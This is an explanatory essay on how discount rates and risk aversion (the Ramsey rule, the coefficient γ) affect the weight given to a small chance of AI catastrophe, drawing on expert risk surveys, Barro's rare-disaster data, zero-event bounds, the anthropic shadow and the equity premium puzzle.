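# Discount rates, risk aversion and the weight given to catastrophic AI risk

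## How risk aversion and discounting change the weight of a small chance of catastrophe

Economists make two adjustments when they compare a possible future loss with a present benefit. Risk aversion puts extra weight on losses that would leave a society much poorer, and discounting puts less weight on a loss the later it comes. Both affect the answer to a question that governments and technology companies now face: if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, how much should that chance count against the higher incomes and better medicine that AI may bring? Economists have long estimated both adjustments from how people save, insure and invest, and from the record of wars and depressions, but it is much less certain whether these estimates apply to an event without precedent.

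The word "catastrophe" can refer to an economic disaster or to human extinction. In the economic literature, a disaster is a fall of at least 15 percent or so in a country's output or consumption per person, and some people survive it. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, distinguishes the two in a public lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He says that output falls and then rebounds after a depression or a pandemic, whereas extinction ends all later consumption and leaves nobody to rebuild.

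### Probability, loss and time

The weight of a catastrophe depends on its probability, the size of the loss, and when the loss would occur. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the loss by its probability and discount the result for the delay. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the loss would occur 30 years from now, an analyst who discounts at 5 percent a year would value it today at about $2.3 billion. This calculation assumes that a dollar is worth as much to a ruined society as to a prosperous one, and it takes the 5 percent rate as given. Economists correct the first assumption with a measure of risk aversion, which also determines much of the discount rate.

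Estimates of the probability vary widely. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It asks them, without specifying a date, how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 round, the median answer was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In the next round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent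 gave at least 25 percent. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies. A survey from May and June 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked instead about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

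These probabilities are for different losses. Most people could survive the event in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, and the AI Impacts question includes futures in which humans survive but have no control over their own affairs. The choice of average also matters. Someone who gives every respondent's estimate equal credence should use the mean, which in 2023 was three times the median. Ordinary disagreements about how to value the loss produce even larger differences.

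### Expected utility and the value of a unit after a loss

Economists usually value risky prospects by expected utility. They give each possible outcome a utility, a number for how well off people are in it, multiply each utility by the probability of the outcome, and add up the results. The best choice is the one with the highest total. Suppose that consumption per person, the goods and services that an average person uses in a year, is c, and that with probability p a disaster destroys a fraction b of it. Expected utility is then

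(1 − p) × u(c) + p × u((1 − b)c)

where u is the function that turns consumption into utility. The most common choice in macroeconomics and finance has constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or log c when γ = 1

The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, determines how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as consumption falls. At γ = 0, an extra unit is worth the same to rich and poor. "Constant relative" risk aversion means that people respond the same way to a given percentage gamble at every level of wealth. For example, someone who would pay 2 percent of a modest income to avoid a chance of losing a third of it would also pay 2 percent of a large income to avoid the same chance of losing a third of that.

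The value of one more small unit of consumption is the slope of this function, c^−γ. After a disaster, consumption is (1 − b)c and the slope is (1 − b)^−γ × c^−γ. Dividing the second slope by the first shows that a unit of consumption is worth (1 − b)^−γ times as much after the loss as before it. Much of the economics of disasters depends on this multiplier. If the disaster destroys half of consumption and γ is 4, the multiplier is 0.5^−4, or 16.

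An insurance contract makes this concrete. Suppose that a contract pays one dollar if the disaster happens this year, and the chance is 1 percent. A buyer with no risk aversion would pay one cent for it. A buyer with γ = 4 who expects to lose half of consumption would pay about 16 cents, because the dollar would arrive when dollars are worth 16 times as much. The multiplier depends steeply on both numbers:

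| Share of consumption lost (b) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

Raising risk aversion from γ = 2 to γ = 4 makes little difference if consumption falls by 15 percent, but it quadruples the multiplier if consumption falls by half. That fourfold increase is larger than the gap between researchers' median and mean estimates of the risk in 2023.

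The multiplier applies to a small unit delivered after the disaster, so it overstates the loss as a whole. The first goods people lose are worth only slightly more than usual, and only the last are worth 16 times as much. At γ = 4, losing half of a year's consumption is about 4.7 times as bad as it would be if every unit kept its usual value. To remove a 1 percent chance of such a year, a person with this γ would give up about 2.2 percent of the year's consumption, which economists call their willingness to pay, against an expected loss of 0.5 percent.

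A high γ also reduces the weight of the benefits. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that even explosive AI-driven growth ending in infinite consumption would raise utility only to that ceiling. A person with γ = 2 would turn down a gamble that either halves consumption or makes it unlimited if the chance of halving were above one half. At γ = 4 the threshold is one in eight, and at γ = 10 it is about one in 500. (The general threshold is (1 − b)^(γ−1), where b is the fraction of consumption lost.) At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, so a large enough prize can justify almost any chance of a loss from which people recover.

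The multiplier does not work for extinction, because (1 − b)^−γ grows without limit as b approaches 1, and at b = 1 nobody is left to receive the extra unit. Jones therefore sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to the utility function, so that being alive has a value of its own. He chooses the constant to match what Americans pay for small cuts in their risk of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption per person. The weight of extinction then depends on this constant as well as on γ, so evidence about γ from recoverable losses only partly determines it.

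### Time and the Ramsey rule

The same utility function governs comparisons between dates. A unit of consumption that arrives t years from now may be worth less than a unit today for two reasons. People may value wellbeing itself less for coming later, at a yearly rate ρ, the rate of time preference. And if consumption grows at a rate g, people in the future will be richer, so an extra unit will add less to their wellbeing. Growth multiplies consumption by e^(gt) over t years and so multiplies the value of a unit by e^(−γgt). Time preference contributes a further factor of e^(−ρt). Together they reduce the value of a future unit each year by the discount rate:

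discount rate = ρ + γ × g

This is the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who published the underlying theory of saving in 1928. With ρ = 1 percent, γ = 2 and growth of 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 5 percent, the top of the 3 to 5 percent range that the Australian Treasury's lecture calls common in economics. At that rate, a benefit of 100 dollars in 50 years is worth about 8 dollars now. With γ = 4, the rate is 9 percent and the same benefit is worth about 1 dollar. The rate can also be negative. If people expect consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year, ρ = 1 percent and γ = 2 give a rate of minus 1 percent, and a future unit is worth more than a present one.

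γ determines both how much more a unit of consumption is worth to people whom a disaster has impoverished and how much less it is worth to people whom growth has enriched. These effects oppose each other when a disaster strikes a growing economy. The table gives the value today of one unit of consumption delivered at a later date, with ρ = 1 percent and growth of 2 percent.

| When the unit arrives | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
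|---|---|---|
| In 10 years, no disaster | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| In 10 years, just after a disaster that halves consumption | 2.43 | 6.51 |
| In 50 years, no disaster | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| In 50 years, just after a disaster that halves consumption | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Higher risk aversion raises the value of help to the survivors of a disaster 10 years away, but lowers it for a disaster 50 years away. Fifty years of growth would multiply consumption by 2.7, so people who then lost half of it would still be about a third richer than people today. The switch comes at about 35 years, when growth has doubled consumption and the disaster would only cancel the gain. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, the rate Jones uses for illustration, the switch would come after only 7 years. Greater risk aversion therefore doesn't always justify spending more to prevent a catastrophe. For a distant loss that people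 survive, whether it does depends on how rich they will be when it happens. Some economists avoid this tension by using separate parameters for risk and for differences over time, in a family of models that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin introduced in 1989.

For extinction, ρ matters more than the full discount rate. Leigh writes social welfare as the expected value of a sum over all future dates. Each date contributes u(c) multiplied by a time discount and a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Extinction removes the rest of the sum, and because the sum is in units of wellbeing, only ρ discounts later dates. If wellbeing stays constant, the whole future is worth 1/ρ years of present wellbeing, which is 50 years at ρ = 2 percent, 100 years at 1 percent and 1,000 years at 0.1 percent.

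Even so, a low ρ does not always favour caution. In Jones's simplest model, AI permanently raises consumption but might cause extinction, and all the growth and risk arrive at once. A lower ρ then raises the value of the lost future and the enriched future in the same proportion, so ρ cancels out of the decision. Discounting affects the decision when costs and benefits fall at different dates, as when a society pays for safety research now to avoid a loss decades later.

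### Reading γ and ρ from behaviour

Economists cannot observe γ or ρ directly, so they usually infer them from people's choices, an approach called revealed preference. For example, a household that pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim shows some aversion to large losses, and one that saves at a low interest rate shows some patience. The most studied evidence comes from financial markets, especially the equity premium, which is the average return on stocks minus the return on safe government debt. The democratic argument for using such evidence is that a government taking risks on the public's behalf should weigh them roughly as the public does when its own money is at stake. Using the evidence also constrains analysts, who could otherwise justify almost any policy by choosing convenient values of γ and ρ.

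Other economists and many philosophers regard γ and ρ as ethical choices. On this view, ρ expresses how much less a person's wellbeing should count because that person lives later, and γ expresses how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone poorer. Neither can be inferred from how people manage their own savings, and people who are not yet born make no trades at all. The Australian Treasury's lecture illustrates the objection by calculating that, at 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus alone would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. This is a good objection to applying a market rate to lives, but a weaker one to the Ramsey rule, in which most of a 5 percent rate comes from growth. Growth is a reason to give less weight to future money, but not to future people. With ρ at 1 percent, one life today would outweigh about 150 lives 500 years from now, compared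 with fewer than two if ρ were 0.1 percent.

Revealed preference also has a practical weakness, because most choices involve modest losses, for which different values of γ are hard to tell apart. For a loss of 10 percent, the multiplier is 1.4 if γ = 3 and 1.5 if γ = 4. For a loss of 90 percent, it is 1,000 if γ = 3 and 10,000 if γ = 4. An estimate of γ that fits everyday behaviour well can therefore make the multiplier for a catastrophe wrong by a factor of ten, even if γ is the same for small and large losses.

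Large losses are more informative, but economists can learn γ from them only if they know how often people expect such losses and how bad they expect them to be. Investors who demand a high return for holding stocks may be very averse to risk, or moderately averse and believe that disasters are common. Economists cannot distinguish between these explanations using prices alone, so they have had to look for p and b in the historical record.

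## Counting disasters in the historical record

The best-known estimate of the disaster probability comes from Robert Barro, a macroeconomist at Harvard. The economist Thomas Rietz had proposed in 1988 that fear of rare disasters explains the large equity premium. Barro thought most economists doubted this because it seemed to require disasters more frequent and severe than the historical record shows. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) tested that belief by counting the disasters in that record.

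### Barro's count

Barro started from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of GDP per person in 35 countries over the twentieth century. Twenty of the countries were members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; eight were in Latin America and seven in Asia. Barro looked for every run of consecutive years in which a country's real GDP per person fell by a total of at least 15 percent. For example, French GDP per person fell by 49 percent between 1939 and 1944, and he counted this as a single disaster of size b = 0.49. He reasoned that the start of a war or depression puts a country into a state in which a large fall is much more likely than usual, and that nobody knows at the time how long it will last. The disaster probability p is the yearly chance of entering that state.

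The search produced 65 falls. Barro removed five that followed the world wars, including a 28 percent fall in the United States between 1944 and 1947. In these cases output dropped because governments stopped buying weapons, and household spending held up, except possibly in Canada. The remaining 60 disasters occurred over 3,500 country-years (35 countries for 100 years), a rate of 1.7 percent a year.

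The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent. Twenty-four were 30 percent or more, and ten were 45 percent or more. These figures leave out the growth a country would otherwise have had. Measured against trend growth of 2.5 percent a year, the average loss was 35 percent.

The average size of Barro's 60 disasters understates how much they matter to someone who is averse to risk. At γ = 4, a unit of consumption is worth 3.9 times as much as usual after the average fall of 29 percent. But when this multiplier is calculated separately for each disaster, it averages about 7.7, because the worst falls have very large multipliers. The ten worst, all in the Second World War, account for about two-thirds of the sum of the multipliers.

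Barro leaves the five postwar falls out of his count, and including them would raise the disaster probability to 1.9 percent. He describes his 15 percent threshold as arbitrary and notes that the same countries had another 21 falls of between 10 and 14 percent. Including those would raise the probability to 2.3 percent. The threshold affects the number of disasters more than their weight, because the extra falls are the mildest.

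### What later datasets changed

In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), Barro and his colleague José Ursúa report that Maddison had often filled gaps in his data for crisis years with doubtful assumptions. He had assumed that Belgian output followed French output through both world wars, and that Mexican output grew smoothly through the revolution and civil war of the 1910s. Barro and Ursúa replaced many of these figures and extended the record back to 1870.

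They also collected data on consumer spending, which is closer than GDP to what people lose in a disaster. The two can move in opposite directions. British GDP rose during both world wars, while consumption per person fell by 17 percent in each, because the extra output went to the military. Across the wartime disasters that they could match in both sets of data, consumption fell by 32 percent on average and GDP by 27 percent.

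Barro and Ursúa (2008) lowered the threshold to 10 percent and found 95 consumption disasters in 24 countries and 152 GDP disasters in 36. They divided the number of disasters by the number of normal years, since a country already in a disaster cannot enter a new one. For consumption this gives 95/2,620, or 3.6 percent a year, and the rate for GDP is almost the same. At Barro's original threshold of 15 percent, the rates are 2.2 percent for consumption and 1.9 percent for GDP. Most of the apparent doubling since Barro's 2006 estimate therefore comes from the lower threshold.

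Both studies measured disasters from peak to trough, and the simplest models treat the whole fall as permanent. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa, 2010) allows for recovery. In its statistical model, a disaster may permanently lower a country's long-run level of consumption, and it also pushes consumption temporarily below that level. The paper estimates that consumption falls by about 30 percent over six years in an average disaster and then regains about half of the loss.

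At γ = 4, an extra unit of consumption is worth 4.2 times as much as usual when consumption is 30 percent down, but only 1.9 times as much when it is 15 percent down. Losses in individual countries can differ greatly from the average. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the Second World War permanently lowered French consumption by only about 7 percent. For South Korea, they treat 1940 to 1960 as one long disaster with a permanent loss of 48 percent.

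In *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks*, Barro and Jin extended this approach to 42 economies between 1851 and 2012 and separated disasters from slower changes in growth. They estimate that countries spend 9.8 percent of the time in disasters, which last 4.2 years on average, implying that one begins about every 43 years. Countries recover 44 percent of the fall on average, but in 42 percent of the simulated disasters the recovery exceeds the fall, perhaps because some wars and depressions lead to better institutions.

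These models keep the probabilities constant over time. Huang, Jin and Zhou, in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters*, let them change from year to year, using records for 42 economies that go back to 1833. They estimate that a country's chance of being in a disaster is 1.83 percent when there are no shocks but jumps during crises, so that over the long run countries spend about 12 percent of years in disaster. For the world as a whole, the estimated chance passes 50 percent in 1914–16, 1931 and 1940–44. It is also raised, to between 10 and 25 percent, in 1928–29 and 1936–38. Some of this apparent advance warning is probably hindsight, because the estimate for each year draws on the whole record, including what happened next.

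| Study | Data | Chance per year that a disaster begins | Average fall | Share of fall later recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barro | GDP, 35 countries, twentieth century | 1.7 percent | 29 percent | not estimated |
| Barro and Ursúa | Consumption, 24 countries, 1870–2006 | 3.6 percent | 22 percent | not estimated |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Consumption, 24 countries, from 1890 | 2.8 percent | about 30 percent | about half |
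| Barro and Jin | Consumption, 42 economies, 1851–2012 | about 2.3 percent | 22 percent | 44 percent |
| Huang and colleagues | Consumption and GDP, 42 economies, 1833–2014 | varies by year | 12 percent (22 percent for falls of at least 10 percent) | 55.5 percent |

The estimates agree fairly well, given their different definitions. But they rely on overlapping records of the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

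### Sixty disasters or three

If Barro's 60 disasters were independent, they would give a fairly precise estimate of the rate. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with a count of 60, would run from about 1.3 to 2.2 percent a year.

The 60 disasters were not independent. Forty-seven of them belong to three global events: 13 to the First World War, 16 to the Great Depression and 18 to the Second World War. Among the 20 OECD countries, the only others were in Spain and Portugal around the time of the Spanish Civil War. Barro mentions in a footnote that one could instead count three global shocks in a century, a rate of 3 percent a year. The underlying rate is much harder to estimate from three events than from 60, because three are compatible with anything from about 0.6 to 8.8 global shocks a century.

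This uncertainty carries over to individual countries. Each global shock caused a disaster in roughly 45 percent of Barro's countries, and the 13 remaining disasters add about 0.4 percentage points to a country's yearly chance of disaster. Holding those two numbers fixed and varying only the frequency of global shocks gives a yearly chance between about 0.6 and 4.3 percent. That range is four times as wide as the one for independent events, and it assumes that future shocks will spread as widely as past ones.

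The later models build in this dependence. Nakamura and colleagues estimate a 3.7 percent chance each year that a world disaster begins, and a 62.3 percent chance that a country then enters a disaster. In other years, a country's chance is 0.6 percent. About four-fifths of a country's total risk therefore comes from world disasters. Barro and Jin find the same pattern. They estimate a 2.9 percent chance each year that a world disaster begins, and a country's yearly chance of entering a disaster is 36 percent during one and 0.66 percent otherwise.

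Adding countries to such a dataset improves the estimate of how far a global shock spreads, but only a longer record can add global shocks. Huang and colleagues cover 82 more years and find only one further candidate, in 1838–39, when they had data for few countries. Four global shocks in 182 years are compatible with a rate of between 0.6 and 5.6 percent a year. The evidence is weakest for the largest losses. Because all of Barro's falls of 45 percent or more came from one war, his data are compatible with such a war happening anywhere from once every 18 years to once every 4,000 years.

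A longer record also makes it harder to assume that the rate has stayed the same. The decades after 1945 were calm in rich countries, where Barro and Ursúa found only nine consumption disasters, four of them in Iceland, compared with 29 elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence or better economic policy may have made global shocks rarer. But luck is also a plausible explanation, because at Barro and Jin's rate of 2.9 percent a year, there would be a 14 percent chance of no new world disaster in the 67 years from 1946 to 2012. Similarly, Nakamura and colleagues' model gives a 60 percent chance that at least one of 24 countries would go as long without a disaster as the United States did after the Great Depression.

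### Missing countries and missing years

Statistics tend to be missing for the countries and years in which disasters are worst. Barro's data have no figures for Indonesia from 1942 to 1948, the Philippines from 1943 to 1946, or Greece during the First World War. He could sometimes compare the years on either side of a gap, but output may have been lower in between. When Barro and Ursúa revised the figures for the Second World War, the estimated fall in GDP increased from 36 to 54 percent for Indonesia, from 24 to 45 percent for Belgium, and from 64 to 74 percent for Germany. Some estimates decreased, such as South Korea's, from 59 to 48 percent.

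Barro's sample of 35 countries also left out China, Russia and Turkey. Barro and Ursúa (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, a review of this research, added them and found some of the deepest depressions on record. Russian consumption per person fell by 71 percent during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war, and Chinese GDP per person halved between 1936 and 1946. Barro and Ursúa also point out that an economy close to total destruction is unlikely to have any data, so some bias remains. Barro lists other cases outside his sample, including a 75 percent fall in Iraq between 1987 and 1991 and 25 falls of at least 15 percent in former Communist countries during the 1990s.

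Bad data can also create disasters that did not happen. If statisticians overestimate output in one year, the next year will look like a collapse. To check for this, Barro and Ursúa smoothed each country's figures, which reduced the number of consumption disasters from 95 to 43 and GDP disasters from 152 to 70. Smoothing removes brief falls as well as temporary errors, so some of the disasters that disappeared were real. Measurement problems can therefore make the count too high or too low, and the missing countries and years mainly bias it towards too few severe disasters.

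All these studies also measure output or consumption per person among the people still alive, so they give no weight to deaths themselves. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, wages rose in many places because labour had become scarce. A method based on income per person could miss the worst part of such an event. Extinction is the extreme case, because it would leave no income to measure.

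### What zero events can establish

Nobody can count past human extinctions, but a record with no events still contains some information. If the hazard rate is h per year, the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − h)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when h is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n independent trials with no event, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in an article with the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

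No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 3.7 percent on the yearly rate. At that rate, the chance of nuclear use in the next 100 years would be 98 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the 80-year record is too short to establish that.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated upper limits on the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so they regard higher rates as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10 percent, and they conclude that the true rate is probably lower than that.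 The genus *Homo* has survived for about ten times as long, which would lower the limit of 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

These are upper limits, and the best estimate could be well below them. Even the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 1 in 870 per century, far below the medians of 5 and 10 percent in the AI Impacts surveys. The figures do not conflict, because our ancestors had no AI, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall say their bound does not cover new human-made risks.

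### The anthropic shadow

One objection to learning anything about extinction risk from our survival is that only survivors can look at the record, and they will always find that extinction has not happened yet, whether the risk was high or low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom generalize this objection in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), arguing that the historical record makes events that could destroy all observers look rarer than they are. The "shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody could be alive to observe.

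Their simplest model has one possible past event, such as a giant asteroid impact. It happens with probability P and, if it happens, kills all potential observers with probability Q. Among the histories in which observers survive, the share that contain the event is

P × (1 − Q) / (1 − P × Q)

If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening (P) and a 90 percent chance of leaving no observers when it does (Q), about 1.1 percent of observers will find it in their records. Observers who took that frequency as P would underestimate it by a factor of nine. The error grows with the event's lethality, and if Q is 100 percent, no observer will find the event in the record, however likely it was. The problem is worst for recent events, because life had time to recover and produce observers after very old ones.

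In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that there are histories we could never observe, but argues that using the historical record to estimate catastrophic risks does not lead to an error like survivorship bias. In the same model, there are three possible outcomes: the event does not happen (probability 1 − P), it happens and we survive (P × (1 − Q)), or it happens and we do not (P × Q). If we exist and find no trace of the event, we are in the first situation, whose probability does not depend on Q. So we can learn as much about P from this evidence as we could if the event were harmless.

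The disagreement is about whether our existence counts as evidence. Suppose there are two equally plausible theories about an event that would certainly have killed everyone. Its chance was 50 percent under one theory and 1 percent under the other. If we count our survival as evidence, it favours the safer theory by 99 to 50, and the probability of the dangerous theory drops from 50 to 34 percent. If we take our survival for granted before comparing the theories, we are certain to find no such event under either one, so we learn nothing.

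The first approach seems more natural in ordinary cases. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but would still have good reason to suspect that the marksmen had missed on purpose. The usual kind of survivorship bias is different because it involves a group in which some members would survive anyway, while a single species has no such guarantee. An analyst who studies only companies that still exist would have some to study whatever the failure rate, so having a sample gives her no evidence about failures.

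The objection is harder to dismiss if the universe contains many inhabited planets. Observers would then survive somewhere even if the risk were very high. It is disputed whether we should reason as if we had been picked at random from the survivors, but someone who reasons this way may still find the anthropic shadow convincing.

Estimates of natural risks can be checked without settling this dispute. The extinction of another mammal species does not remove the people who study it, and craters on the Moon record impacts that would have been fatal on Earth. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall found that their limits are consistent with the extinction rates of mammals and the typical lifespans of other human-like species, and concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to change their results much. The record of economic disasters has a milder version of the same problem. The worst losses leave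 few statistics, and researchers choose countries partly by whether data exist, so the record is biased.

### Why the record gives no rate for AI

One could treat an AI catastrophe as one more disaster and give it a probability of 1 or 2 percent a year, or some share of that. This has some merit because the century of data Barro used already includes any disasters that new technologies, such as military aircraft and nuclear weapons, caused or worsened. AI might also do harm through familiar channels, by contributing to a war or a financial crisis, and the record provides evidence of how much output such events destroy and how fully countries recover.

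Past frequencies are a good guide to the future only if the causes remain similar. The record reflects the technologies, governments and financial systems of its time. It cannot show how much risk a new technology would add, just as death rates in wars before 1945 could not show how many people a nuclear war would kill. It also contains no case of the outcome that concerns people most. The largest fall in the data is 74 percent, and a recovery followed.

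Experience with AI itself doesn't give much of a limit either. Ten years without a catastrophe would put the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the yearly rate at about 26 percent. Showing from experience alone that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. These figures also assume that the risk is the same every year. If AI systems become more capable each year and people give them control over more important tasks, ten safe years with weaker systems are only indirect evidence about stronger ones.

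With so little data, an estimate depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. Laplace's rule of succession, a common formula, starts by treating every annual probability between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. After ten years without a catastrophe, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 12. An analyst who began with the view that such catastrophes are nearly impossible would get a much lower estimate from the same data, and ten years is too short a record to show which estimate is right.

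Estimates of AI risk therefore rely on other evidence, such as tests of AI systems, studies of near misses, and expert judgment about how systems might fail. The disaster record is more useful for estimating γ, since it provides values of p and b to use alongside stock and bond prices.

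## Inferring risk aversion from stock and bond returns

Between 1880 and 2004, American stocks returned an average of 8.1 percent a year after inflation, while short-term government debt (bills) returned 1.5 percent. The difference of 6.6 percentage points is the American equity premium. In the records Barro gathered for seven large rich economies, some starting in the 1880s, the average premium is 7.2 points.

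Investors accept much lower returns on bills than on stocks because they dislike the risk of stocks. Economists can therefore estimate investors' risk aversion, γ, from the size of that risk and the premium that stocks earn over bills. Early estimates were implausibly high, and the possibility of rare disasters is one proposed explanation.

### The equity premium puzzle

Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1985. In standard theory, an asset must offer a high return only if it does badly when people are already short of consumption. The premium on stocks should then depend on γ and on how much consumption fluctuates. If consumption growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and stocks are a claim on everything the economy produces, then

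equity premium = γ × σ²

Consumption in rich countries has grown steadily. In the decades after 1954, σ was about 2 percent a year, so σ² is 0.0004 and γ = 4 gives a premium of 0.16 percent. Mehra and Prescott allowed γ to be as high as 10 and got a premium of at most 0.35 percent. Barro calculates that a premium of 7 percent would require γ = 175. For someone with that γ, a 10 percent fall in consumption would make an extra unit of consumption about 100 million times as valuable.

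The predicted interest rate is also too high. When growth is uncertain, people save a little more as a precaution, which lowers the Ramsey rule's rate by ½γ²σ². With ρ = 3 percent, growth of 2.5 percent and γ = 4, the predicted safe rate is 12.7 percent, but bills have returned less than 2 percent on average. A higher γ widens the gap, and at γ = 10 the predicted rate is 26 percent.

### How rare disasters raise the premium

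Rietz's answer in 1988 was that the bell curve leaves out the losses investors fear most. In an economic collapse, stocks lose much of their value just when people have the greatest need for each remaining dollar. Even a small chance of this can justify a large premium, including in decades when no collapse happens. Barro expressed the idea in a formula that he could fill in from the disaster record:

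equity premium = γσ² + p(1 − q) × [E(1 − b)^−γ − E(1 − b)^(1−γ) − E(b)]

As before, p is the probability of a disaster and b is its size. The standard deviation of growth in years without disasters is σ, and E means the average over disaster sizes. The new symbol, q, is the probability that the government partly defaults on its debt during a disaster, usually by letting inflation reduce the debt's value.

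The expression in square brackets equals the average of b × ((1 − b)^−γ − 1). In this model, stocks fall by the same fraction as output, so b is the shareholder's loss. The other factor is the multiplier from the first section, minus one.

The factor (1 − q) accounts for disasters in which bills lose value too. During the Great Depression, stocks lost 15.3 percent a year on average in the countries with data, while bills gained 7.5 percent. During the Second World War, stocks lost 13.5 percent a year and bills lost 18 percent. Barro judged that governments partly defaulted in 25 of his 60 disasters, so he set q at 0.4. He assumed that bills lose as much as stocks in a default, so these disasters add nothing to the gap between the two returns.

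Companies also borrow, and they pay their lenders before their shareholders, which concentrates the risk on shareholders. If companies' debt is half as large as their equity, as it was for American companies when Barro wrote, the premium is 1.5 times what it would be without debt.

Suppose every disaster halves output, p is 1.7 percent and γ is 3.3. The multiplier is then 0.5^−3.3, or 9.85. Subtracting one and multiplying by the loss of 0.5 gives 4.42, and multiplying that by 0.017 and 0.6 gives 4.5 percent. Ordinary fluctuations add 0.13 percentage points, and the adjustment for company debt raises the total to 7 percent. Almost all of this premium comes from disasters, which happen about once in 60 years.

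Barro then used the actual sizes of his 60 disasters instead of a single value of b. Except where noted in the table, he assumed p = 1.7 percent, q = 0.4 and ρ = 3 percent.

| Assumptions | Premium before company debt | Premium with company debt | Return on bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disasters, γ = 4 | 0.16 percent | 0.24 percent | 12.7 percent |
| Disasters, γ = 4 | 3.6 percent | 5.4 percent | 3.5 percent |
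| Disasters, γ = 3 | 1.6 percent | 2.4 percent | 6.1 percent |
| Disasters, γ = 4, p = 2.5 percent | 5.2 percent | 7.8 percent | −0.7 percent |
| Disasters, γ = 4, q = 0.3 | 4.2 percent | 6.3 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Disasters, γ = 4, ρ = 2 percent | 3.6 percent | 5.4 percent | 2.5 percent |

Including disasters in the model improves both predictions. It raises the predicted premium, and it lowers the predicted return on bills because people who fear a collapse will accept a low return on an asset that may hold its value. A premium of exactly 7 percent requires γ = 4.3. This is within the range of 2 to 5 that Barro describes as usual in finance, and close to the range that he and Xavier Sala-i-Martin think fits countries' saving rates.

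### Many beliefs can produce the same premium

Barro could calculate γ only because he took p and b from history. If every disaster destroyed 25 percent of output instead, the γ needed for a 7 percent premium would rise from 4.3 to 10. The next table gives the yearly disaster probability that would produce a 7 percent premium under his formula for different values of γ and b.

| | Each disaster destroys 25 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent |
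|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 39 percent | 5.1 percent | 0.68 percent |
| γ = 3 | 22 percent | 2.2 percent | 0.16 percent |
| γ = 4 | 14 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.04 percent |
| γ = 5 | 9 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.01 percent |

The historical record rules out the left-hand column, since disasters of that size are much rarer. It is much less informative about the right-hand column. Investors with γ = 2 who expect output to halve once every 20 years would demand the same premium as investors with γ = 5 who expect a 75 percent loss once in 10,000 years. But the multiplier on the value of help after a 90 percent loss would be 100 for the first group and 100,000 for the second. Economists call this an identification problem, because the data determine a combination of risk aversion and disaster risk but not each one separately.

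Using the disaster record reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The previous section gave a plausible range of 0.6 to 4.3 percent for a country's yearly risk of disaster. With the historical disaster sizes, a 7 percent premium implies γ = 5.5 at the bottom of that range and γ = 3.3 at the top. Moving from the higher γ to the lower one reduces the multiplier for a 90 percent loss from about 300,000 to about 2,000.

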